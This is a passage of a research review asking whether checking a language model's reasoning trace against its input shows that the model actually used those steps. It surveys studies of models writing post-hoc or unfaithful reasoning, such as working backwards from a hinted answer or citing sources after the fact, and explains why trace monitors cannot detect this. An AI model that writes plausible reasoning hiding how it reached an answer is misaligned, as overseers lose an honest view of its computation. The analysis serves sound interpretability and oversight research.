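# Does Checking a Model's Reasoning Against Its Input Make It Causally Faithful?

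## Grounded reasoning and causally faithful reasoning

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they give an answer. People read these traces to check a model's work, and software now does part of this checking by comparing each step with the document or image the model received. The input can support a step that played no part in producing the answer.

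Suppose a model receives a four-sentence passage: "The Marlow lighthouse stands on Kerrin Island. Kerrin Island belongs to Dunmore county. The seat of Fenwick county is Holt. The seat of Dunmore county is Ashby." It is asked for the seat of the county where the lighthouse stands. The model writes three steps: the lighthouse is on Kerrin Island, Kerrin Island belongs to Dunmore, and Dunmore's seat is Ashby. Then it answers "Ashby".

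Every step is correct, and the answer follows from them. The model may have used these steps to reach Ashby, or it may have picked the last town in the passage, a shortcut that happens to work here, and written the steps without relying on them. The text would look the same either way. Finding out requires intervening in the reasoning, for instance by changing step 2 to name Fenwick, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the answer changes to Holt.

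### How the trace and the answer come about

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each new token the model runs a computation over everything to its left, which includes the passage, the question and whatever it has already written. The intermediate results of that computation are long lists of numbers called activations. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets the process out as a product of probabilities. With X for the input (instructions included), C for the trace and A for the answer, it comes to:

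p(C, A | X) = p(C | X) × p(A | X, C)

The model writes a reasoning trace from the input, then writes the answer from both the input and the trace. Its continued access to the input matters most here, because it can base the answer directly on the input without using the trace.

A causal graph of this has arrows from the input to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from the input straight to the answer. The last arrow is the direct route, which is computation that doesn't use the written trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the same graph and count reasoning as faithful when the information that matters for the answer travels through the trace instead of the direct route.

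Fu, Bao and colleagues (*Correlation or Causation*, 2025) point out that a token can depend on any token to its left. The architecture therefore lets the answer depend on both the prompt and the written steps, but they note that a model may behave as if some of these causal links were missing, and which ones can vary from task to task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, 2024) had earlier measured this variation by corrupting GPT-3.5-Turbo's written steps and, separately, adding a wrong suggested answer to its prompt. On grade-school word problems, the corrupted steps cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while the suggestion made almost no difference. On the addition of long numbers, accuracy fell from 78% to 76% with corrupted steps and to 23% with the suggestion. They call the behavior on word problems reasoning and the behavior on addition explaining,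 by which they mean that the model writes steps to go with an answer it was already likely to give.

The pattern also depends on the model. When Fu and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-4, corrupted steps lowered its accuracy on the same kind of word problem only from 95% to 93%. GPT-4 may have solved these problems directly from the question, or it may have corrected the wrong numbers as it went.

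The trace may matter more on long problems, because a single pass through the network has a fixed depth, which limits how many dependent operations it can carry out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that written steps get around this limit by letting the model record a partial result and condition later computation on it. The lighthouse example requires only a lookup across three short facts, which may not need written steps, so both routes are realistic there.

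Two techniques examine a model's activations rather than its text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the county's name, from the activations. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see what changes downstream. A probe can show that the model holds the county's name at some point, but only an intervention such as patching can show that the answer depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use patching on chains of facts much like the lighthouse question. They take activations from a run in which a step names a different entity, insert them where the model states the original one, and check whether the answer changes to the one the altered step implies.

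### Grounded, faithful and plausible

A step is grounded when the input supports its claims, or when the claims follow from what the input supports. Anyone who has the passage and the trace can check whether a step is grounded without access to the model. A grounded step can still be false. If the passage had put Kerrin Island in the wrong county, a step repeating the error would still be grounded.

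A trace is causally faithful when the model used the steps it states to reach the answer. This depends on the model's computation as well as the text, so the passage and the trace are not enough to establish it.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026) make the same distinction under other names in *GRACE*, a benchmark for judging individual reasoning steps. A step has "context faithfulness" if the source documents directly support each of its claims or the claim can be validly deduced from those documents alone, for example by combining facts from two passages or applying a rule stated in one. "Process faithfulness" means that the trace reflects the model's internal decision process. They note that a step can have either property without the other.

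In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, but the highlights would not reflect how the system reached those outputs.

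In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied both definitions to language models' explanations of their own answers. They worry that the demand for user-friendly systems rewards plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. Grounding is a stricter standard than plausibility, at least for factual claims, because a fluent invented fact may convince a reader even though the passage doesn't support it. Checking for grounding still involves comparing only the explanation's text with the input.

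"Faithful" has two established meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in work on text generation the word means that the input supports the output, while in work on reasoning it means that the explanation reflects the process behind the prediction. A paper that reports more faithful reasoning may therefore have measured only grounding.

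Some definitions combine the two properties. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. It calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This suits citations, because a cited document should support the claim. For reasoning steps, it is more useful to keep the properties separate, because a model can reason from a mistake and the trace can record that mistake accurately. Nwadike and colleagues allow for this case and use a separate term, validity, for whether the steps are correct and consistent with one another.

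### From computation to trace, and from trace to answer

To say that a model "used" its steps is to make two claims. The first is that the trace reports what the model computed. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats the visible trace as a verbalization of the internal flow of information, one that may omit or distort something that influenced the answer. The second claim is that the answer depends on what the trace contains.

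Either link can hold while the other fails. Suppose the model picks Ashby because it is the last town in the passage, writes three steps that lead there, and then copies its answer from step 3. Editing step 3 to read "Holt" will change the answer to Holt, so the answer depends on the trace, but the trace does not describe how the model picked the town. Now suppose the model works out the island, the county and the seat internally, writes them down accurately, and takes its answer from the internal result. Editing the text does not change the answer, even though the text describes the computation correctly.

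*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a model's written reasoning did not match how it produced its answer. Researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from 4, producing 0.8 because that value leads to 4.

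Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace affects the answer by editing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) objects that such experiments show whether traces affect answers in general, but that it remains hard to tell from them whether a particular trace reflects the model's internal decision process.

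### The four combinations

The table shows the four combinations of grounding and use for the lighthouse question, where "used" means that both links hold. The last column shows what happens when someone changes the county in step 2, from Dunmore to Fenwick or the reverse, and lets the model continue from there.

| | What the model writes | How it gets the answer | Effect of changing the county in step 2 |
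|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and used | Kerrin Island is in Dunmore; Dunmore's seat is Ashby; answer: Ashby | It follows the steps | Answer becomes Holt |
| Grounded and unused | The same text | It takes the last town in the passage | Answer stays Ashby |
| Ungrounded and used | Kerrin Island is in Fenwick; Fenwick's seat is Holt; answer: Holt | It follows the steps | Answer becomes Ashby |
| Ungrounded and unused | Kerrin Island is in Fenwick; Fenwick's seat is Holt; answer: Ashby | It takes the last town in the passage | Answer stays Ashby |

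The two grounded cases have identical text, so a procedure that uses only the passage and the trace cannot tell them apart. Wallat and colleagues describe the same problem with a question about the capital of Germany. A model could take "Berlin" from a document, or it could produce the answer from memory and then find a document to match. It would cite the same source either way. They call the second behavior post-rationalization.

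Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a model doing something close to this. It correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers appended four words of the model's answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still available. Agreement between a model's steps and its answer is no better evidence that the model used the steps. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, observe that the model may take a shortcut from the input and still reach the answer that the steps imply.

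When the steps are ungrounded but the model uses them, the trace is a good record of an error. In step 2, the model puts Kerrin Island in the wrong county, and the rest of its reasoning follows from that. Comparing step 2 with the passage exposes the mistake, and correcting the step also corrects the answer. Step 3 is still grounded, since the passage gives Holt as the seat of Fenwick. Discarding this trace as "unfaithful" would lose the explanation of what went wrong.

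The ungrounded steps in this example lead to Holt, but the answer is Ashby, which is a visible sign that the steps were not used. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern called silent error correction, such as when a trace gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Checking such a trace against the input still finds a real error, but correcting it would not change the answer.

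Actual traces are rarely this clear-cut. Fu and colleagues think a model's behavior is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. For much the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure faithfulness by degree.

### Why an auditor should care

Someone who only wants to know whether Ashby is the right answer can treat the two grounded cases alike, because the steps make a sound argument that the reader can verify against the passage, whatever produced it. An auditor usually wants to know something about the model, such as what it will do with the next passage. If the model follows the chain from island to county to seat, it should still answer correctly when a different town comes last. If it takes the last town, it will fail, and the auditor could not have predicted this from its earlier traces.

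Close reading is only a limited guide to which reasoning steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated how much steps matter by having a model continue its own trace many times from different points. In one geometry problem, two sentences in which the model considers whether it has made an error look equally important. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The other, in which the model found a sign error in a point's position, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged steps from the text identified the important ones better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what the precision of the measurements would have allowed.

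Many papers nonetheless assume that a chain of thought reflects the model's actual computation. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 217 of them build methods or safety arguments on this assumption. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. GPT-4o did the initial sorting from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate, though the medical papers went through further automated and manual checks.

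Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Grounding the explanation in the defendant's file would not solve this problem, because every statement could match the file while the prediction depended on something the explanation never mentions.

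## How reasoning steps are checked against the input

An input check is a procedure that judges whether a reasoning step is grounded in the input. Some checks only label the steps, and others also have the model rewrite the ones that fail. The judge is usually a second model that reads the input alongside the trace. Some systems also translate the steps into logic or code so a program can do part of the judging.

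### Checking reasoning against an image

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) built a check for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models can describe things that are not in the picture and still answer correctly, so a test that scores only answers will miss those errors.

The procedure treats each sentence of the trace as a step. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, receives the image, the question and the trace. It first describes the image, then sorts the sentences into perception steps, which describe what the image shows, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. Finally, it marks each perception step "faithful" if the image supports it and "unfaithful" if not. It does not mark reasoning steps this way, so a bad inference from accurate observations passes the check.

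In one example, a model is asked which of two pictured solutions has more solute. It writes that it needs to compare the particles, that solution A has 5, that solution B has 4, and that the answer is therefore A. The two counts are perception steps, and one of them is wrong. The answer could still be right, because A may still have more particles than B.

The main measure is the Unfaithful Perception Rate, calculated over a whole dataset:

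Unfaithful Perception Rate = unsupported perception steps ÷ all perception steps

To test the judge's reliability, two of the researchers labeled 300 traces themselves. They compared their results with the judge's using an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unsupported steps. The researchers consider anything above 0.6 acceptable, but the correlation for unsupported steps was only 0.56 on the science questions in the sample.

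These correlations measure agreement on the number of steps per trace. If the judge and a person each find one unsupported step in a trace, they count as agreeing even if they picked different sentences. The average trace had about three perception steps and 0.6 unsupported ones, so the correlation of 0.69 is weak evidence that the judge finds the right sentence.

### Repairing the unsupported steps

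Uppaal and colleagues also used a check to change the trace while the model was writing it:

1. The model writes its reasoning.
2. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first perception step that the image contradicts, ignoring small errors that don't matter to the question.
3. The model sees the image again, along with the trace up to that point and a note that the last sentence is wrong. It rewrites the sentence, and the detector checks the new version. The model gets up to three tries.
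4. The model continues from the repaired sentence, replacing everything it had written after it. The detector then checks the new steps.

If all three tries fail, the last version stays in the trace. This happened to 2,217 (40%) of the 5,532 steps that the detector sent back. Uppaal and colleagues think the model probably lacked the visual knowledge to describe these details correctly.

The table gives their results on MMVP, a set of 300 multiple-choice questions about images. Each cell shows the percentage before and after repair.

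| Model writing the reasoning | Detector | Unfaithful Perception Rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.4 → 2.1 | 35.0 → 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL | ThinkLite-VL | 8.4 → 6.5 | 35.0 → 33.3 |
| OpenVLThinker | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
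| MM-Eureka | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

The rate of unsupported steps fell in every row, while accuracy rose in three rows and fell in three. ThinkLite-VL gave 14 more correct answers with the Claude detector and 9 fewer with the Qwen detector, changes small enough that chance may explain part of either. On two other datasets, ThinkLite-VL with the Claude detector improved on both measures. On HallusionBench, for example, the rate of unsupported steps fell from 22.0% to 7.9% and accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%.

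In the third row, the model acts as its own detector, which worked much less well. Uppaal and colleagues prefer an outside judge because models often repeat their own mistakes instead of flagging them.

The evidence for the Claude detector is its F1 score of 97.8 out of 100 on a test of finding unsupported steps. F1 penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a model of the same family, supplied the correct labels for that test, so the score measures how well two related models agree. Claude 4 Sonnet also calculates the final rate, so if both models overlook the same error, the procedure neither repairs it nor counts it. The Qwen detector provides some reassurance because it comes from a different company and lowered the rate almost as much.

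The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Each repair makes the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning, which gives it another chance at the answer. The repair also signals that a stronger model found an error, which is sometimes enough to settle the question. In one example from the rewriting instructions, the question is whether a woman is wearing a hat, and the corrected sentence is "She is wearing a hat."

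Uppaal and colleagues did not run a control for the extra attempts that repairs give the model. In such a control, the model would rewrite randomly chosen supported steps, matching the number of real repairs, and continue from there. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from the extra attempts. A larger gain from real repairs would be evidence that the corrected content affected the answer.

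Their causal diagram includes the direct route, but none of their experiments tests whether an answer came by that route. They tried three detectors that read the model's activations, but used them to predict whether the image supports a step. None of the detectors scored above 26 on unsupported steps. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes, more broadly, that existing evaluations of these models do not adequately test the causal link between reasoning and prediction.

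### Checking reasoning against a text

When the input is a text, a judge can check conclusions as well as observations, because both have to follow from the same documents. GRACE, the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, covers both. A judge receives the documents, the question, the full trace and a list of error types. It labels each step and gives an error type and an explanation for each unsupported one.

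To draw up the list, the researchers had a model criticize reasoning steps in its own words, grouped more than 30,000 of these criticisms by similarity, and merged the groups by hand into eight types. Four concern facts, and the lighthouse passage can illustrate them:

- **Groundedness violation:** the model adds that the lighthouse was built in 1890, which the passage doesn't mention.
- **Contradiction:** it writes that Kerrin Island does not belong to Dunmore.
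- **Confusion:** it gives Ashby as the seat of Fenwick.
- **Evidence neglect:** it claims that the passage doesn't name the island's county.

The other four concern deductions: reversing a logical or causal relation, misreading what an argument claims, breaking a stated rule, and concluding more than the premises allow.

The test set has 2,044 steps from 437 traces. Pairs of people labeled each step independently and agreed well on which were supported (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reached an F1 of 81.5 at finding unsupported steps and 72.1 at naming the type of error. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached 45.8 and 26.9. Without the list, the score of another model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 77.5 to 68.8. Pham and colleagues deliberately chose traces on which model judges had disagreed, so these scores probably understate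 how well the judges do on ordinary traces.

Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, and GRACE's labels do not show why. In some of these traces, the model may have ignored the faulty step. In others, it may have used the step, but the error did not change the answer, as when a miscount still leaves the larger number larger.

Pham and colleagues also used their labels to train models. When they rewarded a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only for correct answers, its accuracy rose but its score for grounded steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for grounded steps raised that score to 74.6 and slightly improved accuracy. FaithRL, another training method, also uses step checks as a reward. A model could score better on both measures and still get its answers directly from the input, having only learned to write better-supported reasoning alongside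 them.

### Translating the steps into logic or code

A model that judges a whole step at once may accept it because it sounds right. Formal checks reduce this risk by turning the step into a statement that a program can test.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each reasoning step into first-order logic. A solver then tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a premise that would make it follow and labels that premise as coming from the context or from common sense. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the next step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This follows only with the added premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. A separate judge can then review the premises.

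Fewer than half of the traces passed this test, from 15% on a set of tax-law questions to 45% on artificial logic puzzles. Those that passed had the correct answer 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 76% to 81% for all traces. Feng and colleagues point out that either the translation or the premises may be wrong, so the solver cannot guarantee that the original reasoning is correct. VeriCoT also supplies premises the trace left out, so the argument that passes may contain premises the original model never used.

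*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the reasoning trace into a small programming language. One model reads only the prompt and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the trace, because a model that did might leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks. A second model then translates the trace into steps, listing what each one depends on. A program runs the calculations and checks that no step relies on a later one. When a step depends on the meaning of ordinary language, a third model judges whether the claim follows from its stated premises.

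The share of checks done by code rather than by the judge model depends on the problem. On competition mathematics, code carried out 81% of the calculation checks but only 11% of the constraint checks. On questions about family relationships, it carried out less than 3% of either kind, so the judge model did almost all of them. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of faulty traces and rejected 11.4% of sound ones.

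When a trace fails, VeryTrace returns the location and type of the error, and the original model tries again, up to five times. With one reasoning model, this raised accuracy on 30 competition problems from 83% to 90%, a gain of two problems. As with the image repairs, the model gets both feedback and another attempt, so the gain doesn't show that the model had relied on the steps it corrected.

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, go further and measure something about the model's behavior. Like the other two systems, NSF-CoT translates facts and steps into logical statements, which it checks with a solver and a language model. It also uses counterfactual attribution, which estimates how much a fact influenced the model from what would happen if that fact were different or missing. Each step then gets three scores:

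- **Groundedness:** whether the full context supports the step.
- **Validity:** whether the facts the model relied on support the step.
- **Utility:** whether the step helps reach the final answer.

In the lighthouse example, the step "Kerrin Island belongs to Dunmore" is grounded because the passage includes that fact. Suppose the model would have written the same step even if the passage had left that fact out, perhaps because Dunmore is the first county in the passage. The step would still be grounded, but it would fail on validity.

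The validity score measures how a step came about, not whether the answer depends on it. The utility score comes closer to measuring that dependence, but a step can be useful to the argument even if the model didn't use it.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it measures about the model's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal and colleagues) | Image, question, trace | Labels for each sentence; a repaired trace | Nothing |
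| GRACE (Pham and colleagues) | Documents, question, trace, error types | Label, error type and explanation for each step | Nothing |
| VeriCoT (Feng and colleagues) | Question, documents, trace | Formal argument, its premises, reasons for failure | Nothing |
| VeryTrace (Zhong and colleagues) | Prompt, trace | Verdict, located errors, a revised trace | Nothing |
| NSF-CoT (Pramanik and colleagues) | Context, trace, estimates of which facts the model relied on | Three scores for each step | Which facts influenced each step |

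### How reliable the judges are

All five systems depend on a language model's judgment at some point. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three such judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. The researchers replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version, so they knew exactly where the error was. This tests whether judges can tell if a step follows from earlier ones, which is only part of what an input check needs to establish.

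The judges caught 83% to 95% of the errors when they were shown the altered step and what came before it. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most, but it also rejected 30% of correct steps, compared with about 10% for the other two. Searching a whole solution was harder. The judges reported an error in about 90% of the altered solutions but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. The judges were all models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

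The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the trace. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, a sound trace of five steps has a 41% chance of at least one rejection.

When the judges missed the exact step, they tended to name an earlier one. This mistake is easy to overlook in a repair procedure like that of Uppaal and colleagues, because the model rewrites a sound step and then replaces everything after it, including the real error. The final trace may well be better even though the check did not identify the error in the original.

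Other comparisons with human judgment give similar figures. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and two of the paper's authors assessed whether traces met particular criteria. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a criterion was met and 81% of the time on which step it concerned. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether source documents supported the sentences of a summary. The most accurate judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate disagreed on up to 29%.

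Judges are worse at detecting what a trace leaves out. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from the solutions, the judges still rated the shortened solutions about 3 for completeness on a scale from 0 to 4. A model that had access to the deleted steps rated them 2.2.

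## What a passed check can and cannot show

Someone who asks whether checking a trace makes it causally faithful may want to know whether a passed check is evidence that the model used its written steps (the evidential reading), or whether checking causes the model to use them (the causal reading). The answers can differ, because a check might help an auditor identify the traces a model used without changing how the model works. Training against a check might also lead a model to rely on its steps, though an auditor would still learn very little from a pass on any particular trace.

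### Two models, one trace

Suppose two models write the same grounded trace for the lighthouse question. One reaches its answer, Ashby, by following the steps in the trace, and the other answers with the last town in the passage. An input check bases its verdict V(X, C) only on the input X and the trace C, which are the same for both models, so both get the same verdict. The invariance argument is that the verdict does not vary with the computation behind the trace. Even a judge that never missed an unsupported step would pass both models.

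In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem about detectors that alter the question or the trace, record how the model responds, and calculate a score from the record. If a model that uses its trace and a model that ignores it respond alike to every alteration, they get the same score. Using a larger detector or collecting more data from the same alterations doesn't change this. Telling the models apart requires a different kind of alteration or an examination of their activations. An input check alters nothing, so it gives the two models the same verdict whenever they write the same text.

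*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes evidence as narrowing the possible explanations to an equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence. Both ways of reaching Ashby fit a passed input check, so the check cannot show which one the model used. Human readers have the same problem, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that their judgments of faithfulness may be unsound.

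*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports a case in which Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a multiple-choice math problem whose correct answer was B. When the prompt suggested B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion. The researchers could not distinguish this trace from genuine reasoning by its text alone.

The reasoning may even have been genuine. On the problems where the model had made such a switch after a suggestion, a fresh attempt without the suggestion succeeded 59% of the time, so some of the switches were probably luck. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) also argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful.

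Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful trace, which help to show how much a check leaves open:

- **Causal relevance:** the steps make a difference to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning. It fails if a prompt wrongly hints that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint.
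- **Completeness:** the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer, though it need not describe every internal operation.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the relevant standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or law.

An input check tests only soundness, and only part of it. Barez and colleagues have also relaxed this condition. In the 2025 version of their paper, they called a trace faithful if it was procedurally correct and reflected the model's decision process. In the current version, they list causal dependence separately and say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. They still call the four conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that exception.

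### How much a pass changes the odds

The invariance argument concerns two models whose traces already match. Over many traces, a pass could still be evidence of use if used traces pass more often than unused ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(used | pass) = P(pass | used) × P(used) ÷ P(pass)

In an invented example, half of all traces are used, and the check passes 90% of used traces and 80% of unused ones. Then 45% of all traces are used and pass, and 40% are unused and pass. The chance that a passing trace was used is 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or 0.53, barely above the 0.50 before the check.

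A passed check can also be evidence that the model didn't use its trace. Models may rely on their traces mainly for hard questions, where they also make more mistakes. If half of all traces are used, and 60% of used traces pass compared with 90% of unused ones, a pass lowers the probability that a trace was used from 0.50 to 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 0.40.

| Invented case | Used traces that pass | Unused traces that pass | Chance of use after a pass | Chance of use after a failure |
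|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used traces are slightly cleaner | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Used traces have more errors | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Repair fixes nearly everything | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third case matters for systems that rewrite failed steps. The more reliably a system turns failures into passes, the closer both pass rates get to 1, and the less we can infer from a pass about how the model reached its answer.

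Collecting more passes helps only if the auditor knows the rates. Suppose a model either always uses its traces or never does, and ten independent traces all pass. The chance that it uses them rises to 0.76 with the rates in the first row and falls to 0.02 with those in the second.

Real pass rates are hard to find, because measuring them requires knowing independently which traces a model used. The nearest substitute is human labels. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), people labeled traces from four language models as faithful or unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues used a small classifier to estimate whether the question and earlier steps supported each step, then tested whether this support predicts the labels.

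The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 633 traces, the number of unsupported steps scored 0.569, the average level of support scored 0.493, and the total number of steps scored 0.575. The *share* of steps that lacked support did no better than guessing, which suggests that the number of unsupported steps mostly reflected trace length. A stronger judge might find more in the same traces. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.782 on the full labeled set, but the researchers had asked it to rate unfaithfulness directly, which is a broader task than checking support.

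The same labels are some evidence of which invented case is more realistic. Annotators labeled 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with correct answers. This counts against the second case, where errors are more common in used traces. However, the annotators judged from text, and Angdembay and colleagues think they could probably see whether each answer was correct. That may have made them quicker to call a trace with a wrong answer unfaithful.

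Evidence from a different measure points the other way. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined a score based on how little a model's answer depends on its trace. After they corrected for models' bias toward certain answer choices, the score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), and less capable models appeared to depend more on their traces. They took this as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness. It is therefore unclear whether a passed check should raise or lower an auditor's estimate of faithfulness in practice.

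### What a failed check can reveal

Input checks are most useful as evidence when they reject a trace. If a trace puts Kerrin Island in Fenwick but the model still answers "Ashby", the answer cannot have come from the stated steps. The text can therefore sometimes rule out that a model used a step, but it cannot confirm it.

This inference works only if the faulty step implies a different answer and the trace doesn't correct the mistake later. A step may also fail the check because the model added a true fact from memory. If the passage had left out the county and the model had remembered it correctly, the step would be ungrounded, yet the model could have used it to reach the right answer.

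Redundancy complicates the inference further. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that models can reach the same conclusion by several internal routes, and that another route can take over when one is blocked. If an error in the steps leaves the answer unchanged, another route was available on that occasion, but the model might still rely on its steps when they are right.

Checks also rule out some false accounts of how a model reached its answer. If a model uses a shortcut to pick Holt, the wrong answer, no sound argument from the passage supports that choice. Its trace must then contain an unsupported claim or a bad inference, which a good judge will find. If the shortcut leads to Ashby, the correct answer, a sound argument exists, and the model can write it without having used it. Grounding checks therefore expose false accounts mainly when the answer is wrong. In the Llama example,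 the prompt suggested the correct answer, so a sound derivation was available.

Repair can destroy this evidence. Once a system has changed "Fenwick" to "Dunmore", the trace looks the same as one in which the model followed sound steps from the start. An auditor studying the model's reasoning needs the original trace and its answer, as well as the repaired version.

### How checking could make a model use its steps

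If faithfulness means causal faithfulness, a check could help mainly by changing a step that later steps take as input, selecting among several traces, or shaping the model's training.

When a repair replaces the trace C with C′, the model draws its answer from p(A | X, C′) instead of p(A | X, C). If the model ignores its trace, these distributions are equal and the repair has no effect on the answer. Replacement can therefore improve the answer only if the answer already depends on the trace, and it does not create that dependence.

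*CASE* (2026) uses two measures that could establish whether the trace affects the answer. The controlled indirect effect measures how the answer changes when researchers keep the question but replace the trace with one that points to a different answer. The controlled direct effect measures how the answer changes when they keep the trace but replace the question. If replacing only the question changes the answer, the model is probably getting it directly from the input. Replacing the trace works best when the indirect effect is large and the direct effect is small.

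Even then, the repaired step may not describe the model's own computation. If an outside detector supplies the right county, the answer may come to depend on the repaired step, but the information in that step came from the detector.

Selection instead samples several traces and keeps one that passes or scores well. This can raise the share of used traces only if the model uses some of its traces and those pass more often than the rest. If the model always takes the direct route, every candidate is unused and the check only picks the best-written one. If unused traces pass 80% of the time, as in the first invented case, three independent attempts will still produce at least one pass 99% of the time.

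*FACT-E* (2026) uses deliberately inserted errors, such as changed operators and swapped concepts, to score candidate traces. In its examples, flawed traces with wrong answers score 0.177 and 0.338, while sound traces with correct answers score about 0.8. These scores help find a good argument. To also select traces that the model actually uses, a system would need some evidence that the model relies more on high-scoring traces.

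Training is the only one of the three that can change how the model handles future questions. But the invariance argument also applies to a reward based on an input check, because two models that write the same grounded trace earn the same reward. Such a reward can increase reliance on the trace only if something else favors relying on it, for example if doing so is easier to learn or gives more accurate answers. Barez and colleagues cite work in which researchers penalized inconsistent reasoning during training. This only partly succeeded, because models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused their answers.

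### A synthetic study of stepwise and skip-step reasoning

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied what training favors in a setting simple enough to control. They trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token in short chains of arithmetic, such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

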